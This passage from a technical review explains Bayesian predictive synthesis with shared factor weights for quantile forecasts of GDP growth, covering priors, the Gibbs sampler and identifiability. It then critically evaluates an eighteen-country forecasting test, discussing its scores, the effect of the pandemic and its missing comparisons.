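This result also follows from the model, and it holds for any starting value of the factors. When the data contain little information, the prior pulls every weight towards zero, and the forecast towards the intercept alone. That default is reasonable for a forecaster who duplicates another one, but poor for four forecasters of similar quality, where pulling the weights towards 1/4 would probably give better forecasts.

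The prior pulls the weights only weakly toward zero at first. Under the settings in the growth application, each starting weight has a prior standard deviation of about 1.9, so weights of 2 and −2 are quite plausible. The data can easily move the weights away from zero, but the prior does little to keep them near sensible values.

Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues avoid this problem in their VAR by adding a baseline, and they include a separate disturbance for each coefficient:

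$$\theta_t=\theta_0+\Lambda f_t+\omega_t .$$

Here $f_t$ contains the common factors. If every entry of $\theta_0$ for a forecaster were $1/J$, the factors would describe departures from equal weights, and shrinking the loadings would pull the combination towards the simple average. This change would add little computation to estimating the synthesis model.

The disturbance $\omega_t$ lets one country's weight depart from the common pattern. In the model of Kobayashi and colleagues, the eighteen countries' weights on one forecaster can move in only five independent ways. If a forecaster predicts Korea poorly for purely Korean reasons, its Korean weight can fall only if a factor moves, which also moves the weights of the other countries that load on that factor. Only a factor reserved almost entirely for Korea could prevent this, and five factors leave little room for such exceptions. The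 disturbance in the VAR is drawn afresh each quarter, so it would absorb a one-off oddity in Korea but not a lasting change. A lasting national change would need a random walk for each weight in addition to the factors, which brings back the 90 moving coefficients that the factors were meant to replace.

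## Estimating the factor model

The number of weight factors, $L$, must be set before estimating the factor model. With too few factors, countries that need different weights have to follow the same pattern, and with too many, the data cannot determine all the loadings. Kobayashi and colleagues fix a moderate number, five for each forecaster and five for the intercept, and give the loadings a prior that makes each factor less important than the one before it.

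### Shrinking the later factors

The prior is the multiplicative gamma process, which Bhattacharya and Dunson introduced in 2011 for estimating large covariance matrices. Let $\text{Ga}(a,b)$ be the gamma distribution with mean $a/b$. For country $i$, forecaster $j$ and factor $\ell$,

$$\lambda_{ij\ell}\sim N\!\left(0,\;\frac{1}{\phi_{ij\ell}\,\omega_{j\ell}}\right),\qquad \omega_{j\ell}=g_{j1}g_{j2}\cdots g_{j\ell},$$

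$$\phi_{ij\ell}\sim\text{Ga}(\nu/2,\nu/2),\qquad g_{j1}\sim\text{Ga}(a_1,1),\qquad g_{jh}\sim\text{Ga}(a_2,1)\ \text{ for } h\ge2 .$$

The product $\omega_{j\ell}$ applies to a whole factor. It gains one more multiplier with each factor, so the loadings shrink from one factor to the next if the multipliers tend to exceed 1. The term $\phi_{ij\ell}$ applies to a single loading, so one country can keep a large loading on a factor that hardly matters for the others.

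Kobayashi and colleagues set $\nu=3$, $a_1=2.5$ and $a_2=3.5$. The average of $1/\phi$ is then $\nu/(\nu-2)=3$, that of $1/g_{j1}$ is $1/(a_1-1)=0.67$, and that of $1/g_{jh}$ for each later multiplier is $1/(a_2-1)=0.4$. The prior variance of a loading is therefore $3\times0.67=2$ for the first factor, and for each later factor it is 0.4 times the variance for the factor before.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
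|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior variance of a loading | 2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Share of a weight's starting variance | 61% | 24% | 10% | 4% | 2% |

Durante (2016) showed in *A note on the multiplicative gamma process* that setting $a_2$ above 1 is not enough to make shrinkage increase from one factor to the next. With $a_1=1$ and $a_2=1.1$, the median of $1/\omega$ rises from 1.44 for the first factor to 5.12 for the fourth, so the prior loosens when it should tighten. Bhattacharya and Dunson had stated that any $a_2$ above 1 was enough, and many later users relied on this. Durante recommends an $a_2$ that is at least 2 and moderately larger than $a_1$, and the settings in the growth application meet both conditions.

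Durante also simulated 100 observations of ten variables and estimated their covariances. With two true factors, the median squared error was 0.065 to 0.067 under three versions of the prior, and 0.081 under a prior that treated all factors alike. With six true factors, it was 0.353 to 0.371 under the three versions and 0.375 under the prior that treated all factors alike. The prior therefore helps most when few factors matter, and Durante warns that it may shrink too much when many factors matter.

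### One round of the sampler

Each group of unknowns has a standard distribution once the others are known, although no formula gives their joint distribution. A Gibbs sampler therefore draws the groups in turn, each from its distribution given the latest values of the rest. After enough rounds, the draws follow the joint posterior distribution. The table lists one round for one quantile level and the first sample of 60 quarters.

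| Step | Unknowns | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing variables | 1,080 | Generalised inverse Gaussian |
| Latent forecast values | 4,320 | Normal |
| Loadings | 450 | Normal |
| Shrinkage parameters | 475 | Gamma |
| Weight factors | 1,500 | Normal, whole path at once |
| Error scales | 1,080 | Gamma, whole path at once |

The mixing variables $s_{it}$ turn the asymmetric Laplace errors into normal ones, so the remaining steps can use ordinary normal formulas. If $e$ is the gap between a country's growth and its predicted quantile, given the current weights, the draw of $s_{it}$ has mean $\tau(1-\tau)(|e|+2\sigma)$, and the normal error has an average variance of $2\sigma(|e|+2\sigma)$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the average variance is 2 for a gap of 1 point and 31 for a gap of 30 points.

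The sampler next draws the latent forecast values. It starts from the forecaster's own distribution for the quantile and adjusts it towards values that would explain the outcome. Suppose that a forecaster's distribution has mean 1 and variance 0.25, its weight is 0.8, the error variance is 2, and the outcome is 1 point above the prediction after allowing for the mixing variable. The mean of the latent value moves to $1+0.25\times0.8/(0.64\times0.25+2)=1.09$. Such small moves are typical. For the United States, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the adjusted distributions matched the forecasters' own except on rare occasions such as the 2009 crisis and the pandemic.

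This step is easy because Kobayashi and colleagues treat every forecaster's distribution as normal. McAlinn and colleagues explain how to handle other distributions. A Student-t distribution is normal conditional on one additional scale variable. If a forecaster supplies only simulated values, the sampler can draw from those values, weighting each by how well it explains the outcome.

The loadings step runs a separate regression for each country. The predictors are the five intercept factors and, for each forecaster, the latent value multiplied by that forecaster's five factors. With 25 predictors and 60 quarters, the prior strongly influences the estimates. For example, if the data alone would estimate a fifth-factor loading with a variance of 0.05, the prior has the same variance and so pulls the estimate halfway to zero.

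Next, the sampler updates the shrinkage parameters from the new loadings. A loading that is large for its factor gets a smaller $\phi$, so it is shrunk less in the next round. The gamma distribution for each forecaster's last multiplier, $g_{j5}$, has a shape of 12.5, of which 3.5 comes from the prior and 9 from the eighteen countries' loadings. If all eighteen loadings are close to zero, the multiplier's mean rises from 3.5 to about 12.5, and the fifth factor's loadings shrink further.

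The weight factors come from forward filtering and backward sampling, an algorithm from 1994. The forward pass goes through the quarters in order. Write $m_t$ and $C_t$ for the mean and covariance matrix of the 25 factors given outcomes up to quarter $t$, $G_t$ for the $18\times25$ matrix of loadings times latent values, $\Sigma_t$ for the diagonal matrix of error variances, and $\beta$ for the discount factor. Each quarter's update is

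$$R_t=C_{t-1}/\beta,\qquad Q_t=G_tR_tG_t'+\Sigma_t,\qquad A_t=R_tG_t'Q_t^{-1},$$

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+A_t\,(y_t-\kappa_1s_t-G_tm_{t-1}),\qquad C_t=R_t-A_tQ_tA_t' .$$

The bracket contains the eighteen countries' forecast errors, and the matrix $A_t$ converts them into changes in the factors. A forecast error for one country affects the other countries' weights through this matrix.

The forward pass estimates each quarter's factors without using later outcomes. The backward pass corrects this and draws a complete path. It draws the last quarter's factors from $N(m_T,C_T)$ and then works back through the sample, drawing

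$$u_t\sim N\bigl(m_t+\beta(u_{t+1}-m_t),\;(1-\beta)C_t\bigr).$$

For example, suppose that the forward pass gives a factor a mean of 1.244 and a variance of 0.152, that $\beta=0.85$, and that the draw for the next quarter is 1.5. This quarter's draw then has mean $1.244+0.85\times0.256=1.46$ and variance $0.15\times0.152=0.023$. Drawing the whole path together matters because neighbouring quarters are so strongly correlated that a sampler that changed one quarter at a time would take tiny steps.

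The error scales also need a forward and a backward pass, separately for each country. Each quarter adds three degrees of freedom, one from the normal error and two from the mixing variable. With a discount factor of 0.85, the total levels off at 20, so a country's scale always depends mostly on its last few quarters.

Kobayashi and colleagues run 4,000 rounds and discard the first 1,000. With 19 quantile levels and 55 quarters to forecast, each forecast horizon takes 1,045 separate runs, or about 4.2 million rounds. The levels do not depend on one another, so several processors can share the work.

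### Simulating a forecast

Each retained round gives one draw of next quarter's quantile for every country. The simulation works as in the single-series case, except that it adds a random-walk step, with covariance matrix $C_T(1-\beta)/\beta$, to the round's final factors and multiplies the result by the round's loadings to get the weights. The quantile is the intercept plus the sum of each weight times its latent value.

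Suppose one forecaster covers two countries with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 and no intercept. If the round's final factor is 1.24 and the random-walk step is 0.10, the new factor is 1.34. Multiplying it by the loadings gives weights of 1.07 and 0.54. If the latent values for the 0.1 quantile are −0.5% and −1.5%, this round's quantile forecasts are −0.54% and −0.80%. The mean over all 3,000 rounds is the point forecast, and the middle 95% of the draws form an interval.

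McAlinn and colleagues add a random error at the end because they want a distribution for the outcome. A quantile forecast needs no such error, so its interval reflects uncertainty about the quantile's value, not how far growth may be from it. The interval can still be wide: when Kobayashi and colleagues applied their single-series model to US inflation, its intervals were much wider than the individual forecasters' because they included uncertainty about the weights.

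### Only the weights have a meaning

The previous section noted that the data identify only the product of loadings and factors. In general, for any invertible $5\times5$ matrix $A$,

$$\theta_{ijt}=\lambda_{ij}'u_{jt}=\bigl(\lambda_{ij}'A^{-1}\bigr)\bigl(A\,u_{jt}\bigr),$$

so an analyst can rotate, stretch or reorder a forecaster's factors, change the loadings to match, and get exactly the same weights. The random walk cannot favour one version over another either, since discounting simply divides the factors' covariance matrix by a number in every version. Only the priors on the loadings and on the starting factors distinguish between them, and they do so weakly. Under the starting prior, which has mean 1/4 and variance 1, a factor of 1 is just 1.65 times as likely as a factor of −1.

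Sign flips change the factor and the loading but not the weight. Suppose the factor is close to 1 and the loading close to 0.8 in half of the draws, and both have the opposite sign in the other half. The weight is about 0.8 in every draw, but the average loading is zero. If the loading has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each half, its 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 0.96.

Most of the loading intervals that Kobayashi and colleagues report cover zero, and they choose not to interpret the factors economically. An interval that covers zero could mean that the loading is small or that the draws mix equivalent versions of it. An interval that excludes zero is also hard to interpret. For average growth over a year, at the median, one forecaster's first-factor loadings were positive in all eighteen countries, with intervals that excluded zero in fourteen. The sampler may simply have kept one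 sign throughout, because changing sign requires passing through loadings near zero, which fit the data badly.

To align the draws after sampling, Poworoznek, Ferrari and Dunson (2021), in *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching*, rotate each draw so that every series loads strongly on few factors, and then match the order and signs of the factors across draws. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) describes a similar two-stage procedure. *Generalized infinite factorization models* (2021) warns that alignment destroys the pattern that a carefully chosen prior imposes on the loadings, and recommends reporting the single draw with the highest posterior density instead. In the experiments for *Tree-Embedded Bayesian Factor Models for Multidimensional Categorical Distributions* (2026), dropping the weak factors and aligning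 the rest made the estimates less accurate.

These procedures handle rotations, reorderings and sign flips, but not stretching. Standard factor models rule out stretching by fixing the factors' variance at 1, but the weight factors have no fixed variance. Comparing countries by their weights avoids this problem, because the weights are the same in every version.

### Small loadings do not switch a factor off

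Leaving the factor variance unfixed also weakens the prior on the number of factors. If factors have a variance of 1, a small loading means a small contribution. But the filtering equations imply that discounting lets a weight factor grow large enough to make up for its small loadings.

If a factor for one country starts with a variance of 1, its contribution to the weight starts with a variance equal to the squared loading. A squared loading of 0.05, typical of the fifth factor, gives a starting precision (the inverse of the variance) of 20, and a squared loading of 2, typical of the first factor, gives 0.5. Discounting multiplies this starting precision by 0.85 every quarter, so after five years only 4% of it is left, which is 0.8 for the fifth factor and 0.02 for the first. If the forecast is 2 and the error variance is 2, the data add a precision of 2 each quarter, which builds up to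 12.8 over the same five years after discounting. The two contributions are then about equally uncertain, and because the discount factor ties each quarter's drift to the current uncertainty, they also drift at about the same speed.

The prior therefore constrains the later factors mainly at the beginning of the sample. They may still affect the weights when their loadings look negligible in a plot, as they mostly do in the growth application, so the analyst has to look at the product of loading and factor.

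Users of similar priors often check whether the last few factors have only small loadings. *Mega-scale Bayesian regression methods for genome-wide prediction and association studies* recommends restarting with more factors if they do not, since extra factors only add computing time. In the growth application, this check would have raised a question in one case, because at the 0.9 level the fifth factor's loadings on the forecaster that uses regression trees were negative in all eighteen countries. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret this as a global adjustment to that forecaster's upper tail, but it could also mean that five factors were too few. Comparing forecasts from runs with different numbers of factors would be a more direct test.

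### How fast to forget

Kobayashi and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.85 so that the weights can adapt quickly, compared with 0.9 in their work on US inflation and 0.99 in McAlinn and colleagues' work on the six US series. A discount factor of $\beta$ effectively uses $1/(1-\beta)$ quarters of data. The table shows the expected number of outcomes below the 0.1 quantile in that much data.

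| Discount factor | Quarters in use | Outcomes below the 0.1 quantile, one country | Eighteen countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 180 |

With a discount factor of 0.85, a model for one country has less than one bad quarter from which to estimate an intercept and four weights for the 0.1 quantile. The factor model has twelve, but they carry less information than twelve independent ones because bad quarters tend to hit many countries together. Low discount factors therefore strengthen the case for linking the weights.

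A higher discount factor would give steadier weights but a slower response when a forecaster's method fails. With a low value, one extreme quarter can also dominate. A year after the pandemic slump, that quarter still counts 52% as much as the latest one, and the estimate uses few other quarters that could offset it. The same discount factor applies to all 25 factors, so the intercepts cannot drift faster than the weights, even if the forecasters' biases change more often than their relative quality.

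### Where the factors start

The starting prior matters less than usual when the discount factor is as low as 0.85. After the first 60 quarters, it keeps only $0.85^{60}$, or 0.006%, of its original precision. In the study of six US series, which used 0.99, the starting prior still had 40% of its precision after 90 months, when the test began. McAlinn and colleagues therefore had good reason to choose it carefully, and their tight prior on the intercepts contributed to the erratic weights.

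Kobayashi and colleagues took the factor model's starting values from their single-series model, in which the intercept has a variance of 1,000 and each of the four weights has an average of 1/4. In the factor model, the same numbers describe the factors, which the loadings then multiply. The average starting weight becomes zero, as derived earlier, and the starting intercept has a standard deviation of about 57 percentage points of growth. An analyst with a short sample or a high discount factor should work out what the prior implies for the weights and intercepts before using it.

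### Crossed quantiles

When separately fitted quantile forecasts cross, Kobayashi and colleagues sort them, a remedy known as rearrangement. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) works out its statistical properties.

Sorting lowers the average quantile loss whatever the outcome. If the forecasts are −0.8% for the 0.10 quantile and −1.0% for the 0.15 quantile, swapping them lowers the sum of the two losses by $(0.15-0.10)\times0.2=0.01$. This reduction is the difference between the levels times the difference between the forecasts, because the rest of the sum does not depend on which forecast is assigned to which level.

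Sorting the quantile forecasts does not change their weights. If sorting swaps the forecasts for the 0.10 and 0.15 quantiles, the published 0.10 forecast comes from the weights estimated for 0.15, so a table of weights by level no longer describes the published forecasts. Frequent crossing also suggests that the estimates at neighbouring levels are noisy. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) estimates the parameters for a whole grid of levels together, in a way that discourages crossing. For the growth application, this would mean handling 475 moving factors in one run instead of 25 in each of nineteen runs.

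### Intervals that are too narrow

The scale of the asymmetric Laplace density affects the width of the intervals, and no single scale suits every shape of data. Sriram (2015), in *A Sandwich Likelihood Correction for Bayesian Quantile Regression*, warns that an interval can be narrow only because the density is wrong, which gives a false sense of certainty.

The variance formulas in *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data* (Ji, Lee and Rabe-Hesketh, 2024) can be used to calculate the size of the error in a simple case, estimating one constant quantile from many normal outcomes. When the scale is estimated from the data, the posterior variance is 64% of the correct value at the median and 34% at the 0.1 level. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true quantile about 88% of the time at the median and 75% at the 0.1 level. At the 0.1 level,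 the model behaves as if it had about three times as many observations as it does, which in a dynamic model probably also makes the weights move too far after each outcome.

Simulations by Ji and colleagues support this. With 200 observations, the R package brms, which estimates the scale, understated the uncertainty about the intercept at every quantile level, and about the slope at the 0.1 and 0.9 levels. Fixing the scale in advance was worse, and some values gave standard errors four times too large. A large scale also biased the estimates at extreme levels, because it skewed the posterior distribution and pulled its mean away from the best-fitting value. Kobayashi and colleagues use posterior means as their forecasts, so this bias could affect their lowest and highest quantiles.

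Several corrections exist. After a first round of estimation, Sriram replaces the asymmetric Laplace likelihood with a normal one that has the correct variance. Ji and colleagues compute standard errors from how strongly each observation's log-likelihood varies with the coefficients across the draws, which takes only one run of the sampler. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) rescales the likelihood until 95% intervals have the right coverage, with much less computation than earlier versions.

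A more flexible error density does not solve the problem by itself. In *Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression*, Han, Kobayashi and Sugasawa (2026), three of the four researchers behind the factor model, used a density with much heavier tails to guard against extreme outcomes. They proved that this density can shift the estimated intercept away from the true quantile, and that the coverage of the ordinary intervals falls to zero as the sample grows. They had to correct the intercept and the intervals separately.

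All of these methods were built for fixed coefficients, but the synthesis weights change every quarter and depend on only a few quarters of data. Until someone adapts a correction to drifting weights, an interval for a weight that narrowly excludes zero is weak evidence that the forecaster matters, especially at the lowest and highest levels.

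## The test on economic growth in eighteen countries

Kobayashi and colleagues tested common-factor weights on GDP growth in eighteen countries and compared them with weights modelled separately for each country. This seems to be the only direct comparison of the two methods. Both combine the same forecasts from four forecasters, with the same error density and discount factors. Only the factor version links the countries' weights and shrinks the loadings.

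### The data and the four forecasters

The growth rates come from a data set built for global vector autoregressions, which are models of how national economies affect one another. *Compilation, Revision and Updating of the Global VAR (GVAR) Database, 1979Q2-2023Q3* (Mohaddes and Raissi, 2024) documents quarterly GDP, inflation, interest rates, exchange rates and share prices for 33 economies. Kobayashi and colleagues started with 25 of these, apparently the full set without its eight euro-area members, and dropped seven that lacked direct quarterly GDP figures for the early years. The remaining eighteen range from the United States and Japan to Peru and the Philippines. It is a pity that the euro area is missing, since countries that share a central bank are natural candidates for linked weights.

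The test keeps India, although Mohaddes and Raissi extrapolated its GDP before the second quarter of 1996 from industrial production. The forecasters' first fourteen years of Indian growth figures are therefore changes in industrial output. All the figures are revised ones from a single 2023 edition of the data, so a forecaster in 2012 would have seen somewhat different numbers.

Three of the forecasters are similar dynamic quantile regressions, fitted to each country separately with a discount factor of 0.9. Regression 1 predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth, inflation, the exchange rate, share prices, and short and long interest rates. Regression 2 adds growth two quarters back, and regression 3 adds the previous quarter's inflation and short interest rate.

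The fourth forecaster is a multi-country model from Clark, Huber and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Growth at Risk Using a Multi-country Non-parametric Quantile Factor Model*. It predicts each quantile from a large sum of small regression trees and a common factor that affects growth in all the countries. Clark and colleagues built it for eleven advanced economies and blended the trees with a linear regression, because earlier work had found that trees help in crises but make little difference, or even do harm, in normal times. Estimating the blend made their forecasts more accurate. Kobayashi and colleagues kept the trees and the factor but left out the linear part, so their version is probably weaker than the original. Their version is also the benchmark for every score in the test.

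The forecasting models were first fitted to data up to the end of 1994. They issued forecasts from 1995 onwards and were refitted every quarter. The synthesis models used the forecasts for 1995 to 2009 to estimate their first weights. The test covers the 55 quarters from the start of 2010 to the third quarter of 2023. The outcome is growth at an annual rate, over one quarter or averaged over four.

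It is not entirely clear whether the forecasts used only data available at the time. As written, the regressions predict a quarter's growth from the same quarter's inflation, share prices and interest rates, which would not be known in advance. Kobayashi and colleagues also describe their forecasts of four-quarter growth as one step ahead, which would mean that growth in three of the four quarters was already known. These may be slips of notation. If not, the scores are too good for real forecasts, although the comparison between the two kinds of weights would still be fair.

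### The scores

The score is the CRPS, summed over quarters and countries and divided by the tree model's total. A score below 1 means the forecasts were better than the tree model's.

| Total CRPS relative to the tree model, 2010–2023 | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Factor weights | 0.925 | 0.757 |
| Separate weights | 1.030 | 0.897 |
| Regression 1 | 1.034 | 0.796 |
| Regression 2 | 1.077 | 0.870 |
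| Regression 3 | 1.034 | 0.798 |
| Tree model | 1 | 1 |

Factor weights had a total score 10% lower than separate weights one quarter ahead and 16% lower four quarters ahead. One quarter ahead, they beat separate weights in seventeen of the eighteen countries, by margins from 2% in Norway to 35% in Peru, with a median of about 9%. The exception was Korea, where they did slightly worse, scoring 0.777 against 0.773. They had the best score of all six methods in fifteen countries, while regression 3 was best in Korea, regression 2 in Norway and the tree model in New Zealand. Four quarters ahead, factor weights beat separate weights in every country and were the best of all six methods in thirteen, with a tie in the United Kingdom.

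Separate weights were a weak benchmark, however. One quarter ahead, they beat all four forecasters they combine in only one country, South Africa. Four quarters ahead, their total was worse than that of each of the three regressions, so using regression 1 alone would have been better. Factor weights improve on the best single forecaster by only 7.5% one quarter ahead and 5% four quarters ahead. The figure of 0.757 looks like a gain of about 24% only because the tree model did so badly at that horizon.

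These totals weight all quantile levels equally, though a growth-at-risk forecast is meant to predict the lower tail. Kobayashi and colleagues report that scores weighted towards either tail gave similar results one quarter ahead, but they show them as plots without a table of totals.

### Before and after 2020

Most of the factor weights' lead came from the pandemic. Before 2020, factor weights had the lowest cumulative score and separate weights were usually second. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the country scores for factor weights, separate weights and the regressions were close together. Every method deteriorated in 2020, but the separate weights and the regressions deteriorated much more than the factor weights, and the separate weights did worse than some of the forecasters they combine. Kobayashi and colleagues plot these paths but give no totals for the end of 2019, so the size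 of the lead before the pandemic is unknown.

A few quarters can outweigh a decade in the total CRPS, because the CRPS grows in proportion to the size of a large miss. Boatwright and Wynne, in *Record global GDP contraction indicative of COVID-19's cross-country effect*, report that GDP in the second quarter of 2020 fell at an annual rate of 59.8% in the United Kingdom and 69.4% in India. Kobayashi and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, in which these falls are about −91 and −118. If a forecast for British growth is normal, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and that distribution is correct for ordinary quarters, its CRPS in those quarters averages 1.4. The total is then 56 for the forty quarters from 2010 to 2019, compared with 92 for the second quarter of 2020 alone.

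No model fitted to earlier data could have predicted such a fall, so it probably worsened every method's score by about the same amount. The scores more likely diverged in the following quarters, when the slump was among the predictors and had changed the weights. If a linear regression has a coefficient of 0.3 on last quarter's growth, the British collapse lowers its next forecast by about 28 points, just as the economy rebounds. Trees predict from averages of past outcomes, so they do not extrapolate like this, which may be why the tree model gained on the regressions after 2020.

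The gap varies with the size of the slump. The table shows the ten countries whose first published fall in GDP appears in *Unprecedented Falls In GDP In Most G20 Economies*, Scoop's news report of OECD figures. The scores are for forecasts one quarter ahead.

| | GDP, second quarter of 2020 | Factor weights | Separate weights | Reduction from linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | −25.2% | 0.938 | 1.066 | 12.0% |
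| United Kingdom | −20.4% | 0.956 | 1.218 | 21.5% |
| Mexico | −17.1% | 0.940 | 1.069 | 12.1% |
| South Africa | −16.4% | 0.897 | 0.989 | 9.3% |
| Canada | −11.5% | 0.990 | 1.387 | 28.6% |
| United States | −9.1% | 0.999 | 1.156 | 13.6% |
| Japan | −7.9% | 0.960 | 1.016 | 5.5% |
| Australia | −7.0% | 0.922 | 1.000 | 7.8% |
| Indonesia | −6.9% | 0.789 | 0.863 | 8.6% |
| Korea | −3.2% | 0.777 | 0.773 | −0.5% |

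The reduction averages 16% in the six countries where GDP fell by more than 9%, and 5% in the other four. Korea, the one country where linking did not help, had the mildest slump. Ten countries are too few to establish a relationship, and the reduction in Canada was far larger than its slump would suggest, but the pattern fits the view that linking helped mainly by keeping an extreme quarter from distorting the weights.

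The pandemic was also close to an ideal case for linked weights, because it hit every country at almost the same time. A regional crisis would be a harder test, since evidence from the affected countries could disturb the weights elsewhere. The Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998 was regional, but the test does not score forecasts for it or for the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, because Kobayashi and colleagues used those years to estimate the first weights.

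### The weights for Japan and the United States

Kobayashi and colleagues plot the weights for Japan and the United States. For forecasts one quarter ahead at the 0.1 level, Japan's weight on regression 1 was positive throughout, and its weights on regressions 2 and 3 stayed near zero. For the United States, the weight on regression 2 was positive throughout, and its 95% interval excluded zero during the 2000s and most of the 2010s. The weight on regression 3 was clearly negative over the same years.

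Kobayashi and colleagues describe regression 3's role in the United States as corrective. The two regressions differ only by a lag or two, so their weights could also be offsetting each other, as often happens when forecasts are nearly the same. The intervals are probably also too narrow, for the reasons given in the section on estimation.

At the 0.9 level, the intervals in both countries widened sharply after the 2020 shock, and the weight on the tree model rose. Kobayashi and colleagues credit the factor structure with this shift. That is plausible, since the tree model coped better than the regressions in many countries at once. But they don't show weights estimated separately for the same countries, which might have shifted more slowly or overshot. The plotted weights are also estimated from the full data up to 2023, so those for 2012 are not the ones that produced the 2012 forecasts.

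For four-quarter growth, by contrast, regression 2 was the main contributor in both countries at all three levels that Kobayashi and colleagues plot (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), even though regression 1 had the better total score. A forecaster's weight depends on what it adds to the others, so the one with the best score need not get the largest weight.

### Correlation between countries and calibration

Linking the weights also makes the countries' predicted quantiles move together slightly. Kobayashi and colleagues show the correlations between the 0.9 quantiles of four-quarter growth for the first quarter of 2015. These correlations are mild with factor weights and absent with separate weights. Such patterns appeared only occasionally.

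The latent forecast values are similarly independent before the outcomes arrive, and they remain nearly so afterwards in most quarters. In the third quarter of 2020, at the 0.9 level, one forecaster's latent values for different countries became positively correlated, and those of regressions 1 and 3 became negatively correlated. These correlations are the correct inference when a forecaster misses in the same direction in nearly every country.

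To check calibration, Kobayashi and colleagues turned the nineteen quantiles into a full distribution and recorded, for every country and quarter, the share of that distribution above the actual outcome. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They were spread almost evenly for factor weights, separate weights and regression 1 at both horizons. The tree model's shares were uneven, especially four quarters ahead, when actual growth sometimes fell in the extreme tail of its distribution.

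Factor weights and separate weights both pass this check, so their difference in CRPS must come from something else, most likely forecasts that were closer to the outcome or distributions that were narrower without being wrong. The check also pools all countries and quarters, so a method can look well calibrated on average even if its forecasts are too low in Norway and too high in Peru, or its distributions are too narrow in 2020 and too wide in 2022.

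### Equal weights and other missing rivals

Kobayashi and colleagues did not compare their method with equal weights, but their table implies a limit on how badly equal weights could have done. The quantile loss is convex, which means that the loss of an average of forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. This is true for every country, quarter and level, so it is true of the totals. A user who averaged the four forecasters' quantiles level by level would therefore have scored at most

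$$\frac{1.000+1.034+1.077+1.034}{4}=1.036$$

one quarter ahead, and at most 0.866 four quarters ahead. Separate weights scored 0.897 at the longer horizon, so equal weights would certainly have beaten them there, with nothing to estimate.

It is less clear whether equal weights would have matched factor weights. To do so, averaging would have had to improve on the forecasters' mean score by 11% one quarter ahead and by 13% four quarters ahead. Gains of that size are possible, since averaging two methods cut the root mean squared error by about 12% in the airline forecasts of 1953. But three of the four forecasters here are nearly identical, so averaging would cancel less error. Factor weights would probably still have scored better, though perhaps only slightly.

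The comparison also lacks a set of weights shared by all eighteen countries, which would need only five coefficients at each level and would learn from every country at once. If it did as well as the factor model, the country-specific loadings would be unnecessary. Partial pooling, which pulls each country's weights towards a common value, is another natural rival. Without it, we cannot tell whether the gain requires factors or would come from any method that steadies the weights. Even a tighter prior on the separate model might have closed part of the gap, because the factor model shrinks its loadings and the separate model has no similar shrinkage.

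### Five factors and one discount factor

At both horizons, Kobayashi and colleagues report results only for five factors and a discount factor of 0.85. Runs with one or two factors would have shown how much of the gain comes from simple common movements in the weights.

The discount factor may matter more, since a value as low as 0.85 probably hurts separate weights more than linked ones. McAlinn and West used 0.95 for forecasts one quarter ahead and 0.99 for forecasts a year ahead, where they wanted steadier weights. The poor result for separate weights four quarters ahead is consistent with 0.85 being too low at that horizon.

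Slower weights are also risky in a period like this one. Masuda and Irie (2023), in *Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, found that synthesis with fixed discount factors adapted too slowly to the burst of US inflation between 2020 and 2022. They improved the forecasts by estimating the discount factors, or averaging over several values, according to how well each had predicted recent outcomes. This requires running the synthesis many times each quarter, which they made practical with a simulation method that updates the previous quarter's results instead of starting again. The same approach would make the comparison here fairer by letting each kind of weight adapt at the speed that suits it. The fixed value of 0.85 may have favoured the factor weights, or a higher value might have hurt the separate weights even more in 2020.

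### No significance tests

Kobayashi and colleagues report no test of whether the differences in score could be due to chance. The countries are far from independent, since much of the gap in all of them comes from the same few quarters, so winning in seventeen of the eighteen is weaker evidence than it looks. If each country were an independent coin toss, the probability of seventeen or more wins would be less than one in ten thousand.

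Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, developed tests for this situation. They model the difference in loss between two forecasters in country $i$ and quarter $t$ as

$$\Delta L_{it}=\mu_i+\lambda_i'f_t+\varepsilon_{it},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the lasting difference in accuracy, $f_t$ contains shocks common to all countries and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly they affect country $i$. One test asks whether the average of the $\mu_i$ is zero, and another asks whether it is zero in each of several groups of countries. When Akgun and colleagues compared the OECD's growth forecasts with the IMF's for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016, they found strong common shocks in the loss differences and little difference in accuracy.

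If the loss differences for growth had a correlation of 0.5 between countries, the test's 990 country-quarters would be equivalent to only about 104 independent observations.

The concentration in time is also a problem. If the average loss difference across countries is zero in 54 quarters and large in one, the usual t-statistic for the mean is exactly 1, however large that one difference is. With three equally large quarters it is 1.8, and with four it passes 2. If the lead of the factor weights comes mostly from two or three quarters in 2020 and 2021, it would not be significant in a standard test on the full sample. A test on the forty quarters before the pandemic would be more informative about ordinary times, but it needs the quarterly scores, which Kobayashi and colleagues do not tabulate.

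The paper's other application, to US inflation from 2014 to 2019, has only one series, so it adds no evidence on linked weights. Synthesis had the lowest cumulative CRPS for most of the 23 quarters when forecasting one quarter ahead, and in the second half of the period when forecasting four quarters ahead. On the score weighted towards the lower tail, however, its one-quarter-ahead forecasts only matched those of the better individual forecasters.

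## Sharing weights by groups, by distance and by order

The growth test did not include a competing method that pulls each country's weights towards a common value. Such methods exist, and others link the weights of neighbouring series, but all rely on something the analyst already knows about the series. Statisticians built them for problems such as election polls, apartment prices and hourly electricity prices. No published test seems to compare any of them with factor weights on the same data, so the evidence for each comes from its own field.

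### Groups

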